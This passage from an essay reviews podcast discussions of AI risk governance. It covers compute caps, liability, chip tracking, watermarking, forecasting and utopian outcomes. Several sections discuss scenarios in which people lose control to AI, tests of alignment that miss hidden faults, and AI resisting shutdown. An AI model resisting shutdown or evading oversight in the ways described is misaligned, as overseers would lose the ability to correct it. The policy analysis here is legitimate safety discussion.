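| Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
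| Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | A safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case guaranteeing limited risk, with proof of control and a permanent off switch |
| Above either cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Aguirre thinks regulation would take years, so he would start with liability. Companies could still build or run a system with all three properties, but they would have to pay for any harm it did, even if nobody could prove fault, and their executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. A company could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive, small or reliably controllable.

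The caps would not limit AI capabilities for long by themselves. Aguirre notes in the essay that the computation needed for the same performance in image recognition has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the largest models improved that fast, then after five years developers could match a model at the cap with about a hundredth of the computation (2.5⁵ ≈ 98), which would put them only at the reporting threshold. At the slower rate Danny Hernandez measured, this would take nearly nine years. Aguirre proposes letting an international agency lower the cap as algorithms improve, but each reduction would restrict more ordinary computing.

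Greenberg asked why the world couldn't simply agree not to build superintelligence, and what good American limits would do without China. Aguirre answered that both governments must conclude, out of self-interest, that they couldn't control it. They would then stop their own companies and work together to stop everyone else, much as the United States and the Soviet Union backed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the essay's example, the United States pauses the largest training runs first and warns that it may lift the pause if other countries refuse to follow.

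Aguirre rejects the claim that someone will always build a powerful technology. Like Woods, he points to technologies that countries have voluntarily left alone, such as engineering human embryos for advantage. But he writes that the record of preventing major powers from developing something they badly want "isn't great". His plan therefore depends on persuading the US and Chinese governments, and he admitted that neither yet shared his view.

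He thought open models, which anyone can download and modify, had done little harm so far. He expected disaster if a company released an autonomous system with expert-level general intelligence as an open model, but didn't know where the threshold for danger lay. The essay doesn't exempt open models from regulation, and says regulators should assume that users will remove any safeguard they can. Since nobody can recall a downloaded model, regulators would have to set a threshold before they knew the right one.

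### When competition rewards harm

Rönn founded a carbon-accounting company before turning to AI. In Clearer Thinking's *Darwinian Demons* (2025), he defined a Darwinian demon as a selection pressure that rewards an agent for behaving in a way that harms others. Aguirre wants the law to resist this pressure. Greenberg suggested that for evolution to apply outside biology, people must copy something, the copies must vary, and some must outlast others.

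Academic science fits this description. Universities and funders want good researchers, but quality is hard to measure, so they count papers and citations. A researcher can raise the count by analyzing the same data in different ways until something looks significant. With the usual 5% threshold, someone who runs 20 independent tests on pure noise has a 64% chance of at least one false positive (1 − 0.95²⁰). People who do this publish more, win more grants and train more students, who learn the same habits. Honest rivals have to match them or leave, so bad science can spread even if nobody wants it.

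Greenberg objected that selection also works on groups, so groups that damage themselves should eventually lose to groups that cooperate. Rönn agreed but pointed out that this requires some groups to survive. In his simulations of predators and prey, the predators often became so good at hunting that they ate all the prey and then starved.

Rönn sees the same pressure in the AI race. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction, but none of them signed the call for a pause. A company that stopped would lose investors and staff to its rivals. Rönn adds that each leader can excuse weaker safety testing by thinking that the good guys ought to win. As an example of money prevailing, he cites OpenAI's board dismissing Sam Altman in 2023. The board had to take Altman back after he turned to Microsoft, the company's main funder,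 and threatened to bring the best staff with him.

The comparison with evolution explains why replacing one greedy executive would change little, but it makes the race look more automatic than it is. Natural selection can't foresee extinction, whereas these executives described the danger in writing. There are also only a few of them. They still need a way to know that the others have stopped too, and people can build one.

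Rönn worries more about a gradual loss of power than about a sudden takeover. Even the harshest dictators need workers, so they have some reason to keep people alive and reasonably well. If companies and states can turn money directly into AI labour, that reason disappears, and people might live like rats in a city built by others for purposes they can't understand. Aguirre's greatest fear is similar. He thinks the economy already pursues simple targets such as engagement and growth too hard, and that AI would make this much worse. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) likewise argues that people can lose control to AI that is far below superintelligence.

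### Checking that rivals comply

Rönn's company, Lucid Computing, develops ways to track where AI chips are, so he has a commercial interest in the remedy he recommends. In one method the essay describes, a station sends a message to a chip, which signs it with a secret key and returns it. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within two milliseconds proves that the chip is within 300 kilometres of the station.

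Rönn would eventually like chips to block the training of a model unless there is proof that it will be safe. Greenberg doubted that this was realistic when so many companies already make general-purpose models, and Rönn conceded that it wasn't. He expected governments to accept such controls only after a near-disaster like the Cuban Missile Crisis. In the meantime, the United States could refuse to sell chips to data centres in countries such as Saudi Arabia unless the buyers let it track the chips. The technology would then be ready when a wider agreement became possible.

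Rönn partly acknowledged an awkward side effect of this plan. American export controls have already cut China off from the best chips, and China is building its own supply chain in response. If it succeeds, China, the country whose cooperation matters most, will no longer depend on the bottleneck that makes tracking possible. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* also treats the chip supply chain as a significant source of leverage, but presents domestic regulation as more promising than restraint between countries.

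A world government could punish anyone who cheated, but Rönn feared it would become a permanent police state. He preferred to give each essential supplier a kind of vote. No company can make advanced chips alone, so any one of these suppliers could refuse to supply a project it thought dangerous. Suppliers would first need to know what their customers were doing, and they would have to turn away a great deal of money despite the same financial pressure that keeps the AI companies racing.

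Greenberg's proposal for watermarks on AI text faces a small version of this problem. In episode 270 he said that every large AI company should introduce them to discourage cheating in schools and fake posts online. He did not say whether the law should require them. Each time the model writes a word, the method he described chooses a different half of the words in the language, makes them slightly more likely, and makes the rest less likely. A detector with access to these choices counts how often the text uses a favoured word. In 200 words of human writing the count should be near 100, give or take about 7, so a count of 130 would be very hard to explain by chance.

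A listener suggested that companies hadn't introduced watermarks because the technology wasn't reliable. Greenberg added that someone could have a second AI system reword the text, or switch to a company that didn't use watermarks. But he replied that a person involved had told him at least one company's method worked, and that even an imperfect watermark would deter people who cheat only because it is effortless. He accepted his producer's point that very short answers would escape detection. His reply is reasonable for those people, but the approach needs all the large companies to act together, and people could still use open models to avoid watermarks.

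### Institutions, and the faults tests miss

Whether any of these rules would work depends on the institutions that write and enforce them. Alfour, who founded Conjecture with Connor Leahy, thinks these institutions are badly out of date. In Clearer Thinking's *Is AI going to ruin everything?* (2025), he answered the title's question with "most likely", though he thought people could do a lot to prevent it. His first worry is the pace of technology in general, which AI speeds up. He likes to illustrate this with a graph of the largest area that a bomb built for a million dollars could destroy, which grows over time until it covers the Earth. He also worries that autonomous AI agents could make progress too sudden for anyone to manage.

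He proposed testing institutions by asking how people would react to news that anyone could build a nuclear bomb for under $1,000. He thought that people in a well-run world would be delighted and think of new ways to reshape the landscape, whereas people today would be terrified. This test is too strict, since one murderous person would justify the terror even in a well-run world.

Greenberg gave several reasons why institutions decay, such as staff who put the organisation's survival before its purpose, and layers of managers who lose touch with the work. Alfour thinks companies and families decay too, and that large institutions decay faster. He would give every law and institution an expiry date, so that somebody has to make the effort to renew it, and would try new rules in one city before imposing them on a country. Greenberg doubted that Americans could now write a better constitution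 than the one they have, but he agreed that lawyers start looking for ways around a law as soon as it passes and that legislators rarely respond in time. An expiry date would suit a cap on computation that needs regular revision, but companies would also know exactly when to lobby.

Alfour is just as doubtful about the tests developers use to check alignment. He expects them to catch easy faults, such as invented facts or a chatbot that agrees with whatever the user seems to want, but to miss harder ones. An AI adviser might damage someone's life over several months without the person tracing the harm to it. A system might also do harm without any detectable bad intent, so developers who looked inside it for lies would find none. Alfour compared this to people who have learned never to have bad intentions that others could blame, but who still hurt others through their compulsions. Developers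 also train against each test they think of, so faults may remain after they run out of new tests.

Greenberg asked why companies couldn't keep trying, fixing what went wrong and trying again. Alfour said this could work if an international agreement let agents take on longer tasks only after they had proved safe on shorter ones. But companies want to automate AI research as soon as possible, which would end the process before they had learned enough from it. This is a better argument than his claim that current systems are plainly unaligned, because he uses the word so strictly that even a child isn't aligned with itself. People manage to live with one another even though none of them meets that standard.

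Greenberg finally asked what to do when experts disagree so widely about AI. Alfour advised outsiders not to wait for a consensus, because it won't come. He said they should give some probability to AI going well, some to one group using it to dominate, and some to extinction. A government can then look for a policy that helps in all three cases, or prepare separate plans and decide in advance which events would trigger each one. He wanted the experts to debate in public and look for measures that both sides could accept.

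### Policy in late 2026

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which goes further than Aguirre's proposals. It would ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place, and make it American policy to seek a worldwide ban. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill's definition of superintelligence includes systems that only match human abilities across a broad range of tasks, which is closer to what most people call AGI. Aguirre would allow some systems of that kind under strict conditions, especially if they couldn't act on their own. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that several AI company employees supported the bill but that it faced long odds in a Republican-controlled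 Congress.

The White House has relied on voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December, in a story The Jerusalem Post ran as *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that officials had met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The six companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026), set January dates for control standards and board reviews. Aguirre's scheme also includes outside audits, but it requires a developer to get a national authority's approval before releasing a model. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes the accord containing the December deadlines as nonbinding, so a company that fell behind its rivals could abandon its commitments and no court could enforce them.

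## Forecasts of progress and more hopeful views

How urgent such measures are depends on how soon AI will outperform people and how likely that is to end badly. Dwarkesh Patel, Holden Karnofsky, Adam Russell and Nick Bostrom were more hopeful on the show than Soares, though none denied the danger.

### Dwarkesh Patel's timeline

Patel has interviewed the heads of several AI companies on his podcast. In Clearer Thinking's *Human evolution and AI evolution (with Dwarkesh Patel)* (2024), he gave no date for AGI and no probability of disaster, and said he was undecided about how AI would turn out. He had noticed that the company heads disagreed about timing. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei seemed to believe that making existing systems bigger would produce AGI within a few years, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta seemed to see AI as a useful product that would gradually improve.

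Patel's thinking started from prehistory. Several human species were alive 50,000 to 60,000 years ago. Then the descendants of perhaps 1,000 to 10,000 people spread across Eurasia and displaced the rest. Patel thinks any genetic change behind this can't have been large. The cause may have been cultural, if one group found a way to keep the knowledge that others lost when their elders died. He compared the change to "unhobbling", a term from AI forecasting for a small change that makes a system much more powerful, such as letting a model use a computer.

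The comparison with humans can also be used to argue against a sudden leap in AI. Patel cited Quintin Pope, who argued that humans advanced rapidly once they stopped losing so much of what earlier generations had learned. AI developers never had that problem, since they can train each new model on all the data they used for the last one. Greenberg concluded that something else would have to drive a sudden leap.

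Patel thought a great deal depended on whether AI could move quickly from human level to superintelligence, and said less caution would make sense if it couldn't. Greenberg's main challenge was that even human-level AI would upend the world if a company could run a million fast copies of it, like the million Turings he had described to Meindertsma. Patel accepted this, but thought people would need years to learn how to organise the copies, as they have spent thousands of years learning to run states and companies. His reply is only partly convincing, because he also said that companies of AI workers could experiment far more than human ones.

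Patel called such a company an AI firm and thought it would easily outcompete human rivals. A chief executive today sees a tiny part of what happens in the business, but copies of one AI manager could read every customer complaint and merge what they had learned. If a team worked unusually well, like the one that started SpaceX, the firm could make a thousand copies and give each a different problem. Training costs would also favour large firms. If training a model cost $1 billion, a firm with a million AI workers would pay $1,000 per worker, while a firm with a thousand would pay $1 million. Small firms might avoid this by renting models from a developer with many customers. Patel didn't know whether one firm would dominate, but he found it worrying that nobody could rule it out.

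According to the notes to his July 2025 interview on the Limitless Podcast, Patel put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 60%. His forecast changed sharply in the autumn of 2026. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) recalls that earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least "the better part of a decade" away. He now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects it to equal or surpass the best experts in every field soon afterwards, by 2030 and plausibly in 2027.

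Progress in mathematics did much to change Patel's mind. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in the autumn of 2026 OpenAI's AI took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Patel also points to evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. METR found that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, and that most of the gain probably came from using AI. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Better AI would then be better at AI research, which could produce the kind of leap that Greenberg thought needed another cause.

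The philosopher Toby Ord has objected that AI can prove theorems but has shown very little sign of asking powerful questions or opening new fields. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, whereas an AI company mainly wants a training method that works, even if nobody knows why.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) addresses a harder objection from Cindy Wu, who argued that most of the work is turning a vague goal such as general intelligence into a score that a system can raise without gaming it. Patel suggested several such scores, including how well a model predicts text it has never seen and how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. These measures are sensible but don't fully answer her, because a system can excel at hard tests and still lack ordinary abilities. Patel himself says that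 GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't do his video editor's job. He expects automated research to close this gap by fitting as much progress into one year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6, which is the least certain step in his forecast.

Other forecasters still disagree widely about dates. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and that his median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance of such an explosion above 50% and expects superintelligence in 2027. Both think even a 20% chance is high enough for governments to need a serious plan.

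### More minds, and faster growth

When Karnofsky appeared in Clearer Thinking's *The most important century (with Holden Karnofsky)* (2025), he worked at Anthropic, where he helped design its safety policy for more powerful models. He had earlier co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and helped run the grantmaker Open Philanthropy.

According to a summary of *The most important century (with Holden Karnofsky)* (2025), Karnofsky thinks output per researcher falls because the first people in a field make the easiest discoveries, and those who come later need more time and money for each new one. He doesn't conclude that talent has declined, since the world now has plenty of gifted researchers working on harder problems.

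AI could outweigh this decline by adding a vast number of minds. If each researcher discovers half as much as before, four times as many researchers still make twice as many discoveries. The mathematical results that changed Patel's mind are early evidence for this, because mathematics is one of the oldest fields and people had failed for decades to solve some of the problems. But more minds would speed up some fields much more than others, because a computer can check a proof, while a new drug still has to go through trials in patients.

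Karnofsky thinks people misjudge the future because they have known only an unusual period. Before the Industrial Revolution the world economy almost never grew by 1% a year, and since then it has grown by a few percent. That can't continue for long on a historical scale. At 2% a year for 10,000 years, the economy would multiply by

1.02^10,000 ≈ 10⁸⁶

and would have to fit many times today's total output into every atom in the galaxy. Karnofsky had already argued on 80,000 Hours, a careers podcast, in 2021 that growth was too fast to last much longer. Before it slows, though, it could speed up. He said that extending the whole historical trend, in which growth itself has accelerated, would predict explosive growth, but that a collapse was also possible. AI makes the explosion easier to imagine, because people take decades to raise and educate a scientist, whereas a company can copy an AI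 researcher as fast as it can obtain chips.

He watches for the point when AI can do the work of the best human AI research teams. He guessed that superintelligence would follow 6 to 12 months later, and wanted extreme caution from then on. He also saw some hope in those months, since so many capable AI researchers might make rapid progress on safety. He thought AI systems might also turn out to have fairly human values. He called a good result after a careless effort "success without dignity".

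Karnofsky therefore accepts that the danger is real but doubts that disaster is nearly certain. He called natural selection "a bit of a worst case" for training an AI, which weakens Soares's comparison with evolution. Developers, unlike natural selection, can examine what they have made and change the training. He favoured technical work along with regulation of AI and bioweapons, but opposed broad limits on innovation. The weakness is that, in the months he is hopeful about, he relies on AI to make AI safe when people may not yet know whether to trust it. The summary doesn't include Greenberg's objections, but the questions Clearer Thinking lists for the episode include whether control over AI can grow along with its power.

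### From predictions to decisions

Aguirre co-founded Metaculus, the forecasting site on which Peter Wildeford had ranked highly. On Clearer Thinking in July 2025, Greenberg asked Aguirre why prediction markets had proved less useful than some people had hoped. His answer is relevant to how people can use forecasts of AI risk, although it wasn't about AI risk itself.

He thinks Metaculus works best on controversial questions with precise wording, where it gives people a shared estimate to refer to. He compared it to Wikipedia, which contains mistakes but is a good guide to what people generally accept. He said that nobody knows how accurate its AI forecasts are, but that almost no one without inside knowledge could expect to do better. Even if he is right, the best available forecast may still be poor, and a government needs to know how far it can rely on it.

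Good predictions are also only a small part of making a decision. A decision-maker needs a goal, a set of options and a forecast of each option's outcome. A government that knew only when AGI would arrive couldn't decide whether to order a pause. It would need forecasts of the chance of disaster with and without a pause, and it could later check only the forecast for the option it chose. Aguirre wanted to build tools that help people work out their goals and then identify which predictions they need.

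He also saw speed as an obstacle, because people often need many detailed forecasts at once and a question on Metaculus takes days to attract answers. He expected AI forecasters to match the site's accuracy soon and to answer immediately, but he doubted that they could be much more accurate than the site on complicated subjects.

Russell, an anthropologist who directed the AI division of the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, described another obstacle, a cultural one, in Clearer Thinking's *AI apocalypticism vs. AI optimism (with Adam Russell)* (2024). He said officials see themselves as the people who decide, and some take offence when a crowd proves more accurate. He had helped set up the forecasting platform INFER, and he wanted forecasters to explain their reasons because even someone who turns out to be wrong may have noticed a sign that everyone else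 missed.

Greenberg suggested that forecasters add something only when they disagree with the crowd without being less accurate. Prediction markets do pay extra for this, though Greenberg thought they didn't and Russell agreed. A trader who buys a one-dollar contract at 20 cents, when most people think the event unlikely, makes 80 cents if it happens, while someone who buys at 90 cents along with the crowd makes 10. Russell's stronger point is that you can't tell from a price why anyone traded.

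### Apocaloptimism

Russell coined "apocaloptimism" for the view that AI could plausibly lead to catastrophe or to enormous benefits, and that people should take both possibilities seriously. Greenberg mainly challenged him on why there couldn't be a middle ground, in which AI made people somewhat more productive and otherwise changed little. Russell said this might happen but thought it less likely than either extreme. He followed the historian Yuval Noah Harari in saying that AI differs from earlier inventions because it can learn, change itself and make decisions. He also pointed out that benefits and harms can have the same source. For example, a personal AI doctor has to know a great deal about its patient, and someone else could use that knowledge to manipulate them.

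Greenberg sorted opinion on AI into four camps:

- **Catastrophe:** Eliezer Yudkowsky, for example, expects AI to kill everyone.
- **Paradise:** Ray Kurzweil expects people to merge with machines and live far better lives.
- **A useful tool:** Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng think AI matters but won't transform the world.
- **Present harms:** critics of this kind worry about biased algorithms and about social media that feeds people's outrage.

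Russell added a camp of people who want to build AI regardless of its effects because they believe an adversary will build it if they don't. The camps are roughly useful, but some people belong in several, and many of those racing to build AI also fear it.

Clearer Thinking's guest thought the camps could agree on more than they realised. Paraphrasing the computer scientist Stuart Russell, he said developers should "stop trying to make AI safe and start making safe AI". Developers trying to make AI safe usually build a model and then test whether anyone can get it to misbehave. Safe AI would be a different kind of system, designed from the start to understand cause and effect, examine its own thinking and let people see how it reaches its answers. He argued that such a system would reduce both today's bias and the risk of extinction.

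Greenberg asked where the two aims would call for different strategies. Russell conceded that Yudkowsky's camp might want to shut everything down, but said that audits, more transparency and more money for safety would help with both. General measures would, but an audit for racial bias in lending wouldn't show whether a system would resist being switched off. The deeper redesign could help more, though nobody had yet built a general system that way. Russell accepted the danger, offered no timeline and preferred redesign to a halt. He also thought people would need AI to solve coordination problems, for example by finding views that hostile groups share.

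### Bostrom's solved world

Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia (with Nick Bostrom)* (2024) is mostly about what happens if AI goes well. Bostrom, a philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* in 2014, said in the August episode that he had set aside the problems of alignment, governance and the treatment of conscious machines to explore that question. He still thought most people's effort should go into reaching that future safely.

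In his idea of a vulnerable world, Bostrom compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white (beneficial) or grey (mixed in their effects), but the urn may hold a black ball, a technology that destroys civilisation. Greenberg asked how likely people were to draw one. Bostrom gave no probability, but said AI timelines looked "fairly short", so a black ball would probably come from AI short of superintelligence, such as a tool for designing biological weapons. He said superintelligence would also be a risk, but if it went well it could protect people from many of the others.

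One defence would be to watch everyone all the time. Bostrom had imagined a collar with cameras and microphones and named it the "freedom tag" to emphasise how Orwellian it was. Greenberg pressed him for a version that wouldn't be a dictatorship. He offered the example of a village, where people know each other's records and cheats can't simply move on to new victims. But villagers watch one another, while a state with such collars would watch everyone and might not let anyone watch it. Bostrom said his instincts were against the state but that he didn't know which arrangement would make the future go best.

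In a solved world, people no longer have to work or struggle for anything practical because machines do the work better. In a plastic world, they can also reshape their surroundings, bodies and minds almost at will. Bostrom thought people could in principle get most of this without superintelligence if they had unlimited time to write a separate program for every task, but he expected AI to achieve it first because building one system that learns every task is much easier.

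Greater wealth hasn't freed people from work so far. The economist John Maynard Keynes predicted almost a century ago that people would become four to eight times richer and barely need to work. Bostrom estimated that they now work perhaps 25% less and have spent most of the gain on consumption, some of it for status. If one billionaire builds a 200-metre yacht and another builds a 210-metre one, the first will want a longer one, and economic growth can't give both of them the longest yacht in the world. People would still have such desires in a solved world, but they couldn't satisfy them by working, because hardly anyone would pay for human labour.

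Greenberg's main challenge was that people might have no purpose once their practical needs were gone. A friend had told him that she would still rather discuss her problems with him than with an AI, but that this was no longer true of all her friends, and he wondered how long she would still prefer him. Bostrom took the worry seriously. He compared practical needs to the hard outer shell that gives an insect's soft body its shape, and asked what would give life its shape without them.

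Bostrom started with pleasure, which he thought people dismiss too easily, and then added things worth enjoying, such as beauty and understanding. People could also set themselves artificial goals. Golfers don't need the ball to be in the hole, and they could carry it there, but the rules make the game worth playing. Other purposes would be less artificial because they come from other people. If a friend wants a wedding speech that the speaker wrote, an AI can't supply it, however well it writes. He expected quieter values, such as keeping up traditions, to matter more once urgent needs no longer hid them, just as stars become visible after sunset.

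Greenberg objected that talking to an AI that wasn't conscious would lose much of its meaning for him. Bostrom replied that people might stop thinking about whether their AI companions were conscious, and that some of these companions might be. But even if people stopped thinking about it, they might still have lost something.

Bostrom's answer to the loss of purpose is more persuasive, since people already choose difficult hobbies and value what their friends make for them. But it assumes that people would still have an income after their labour lost its value, and Kristian Rönn feared that the owners of AI would no longer have a reason to provide one.
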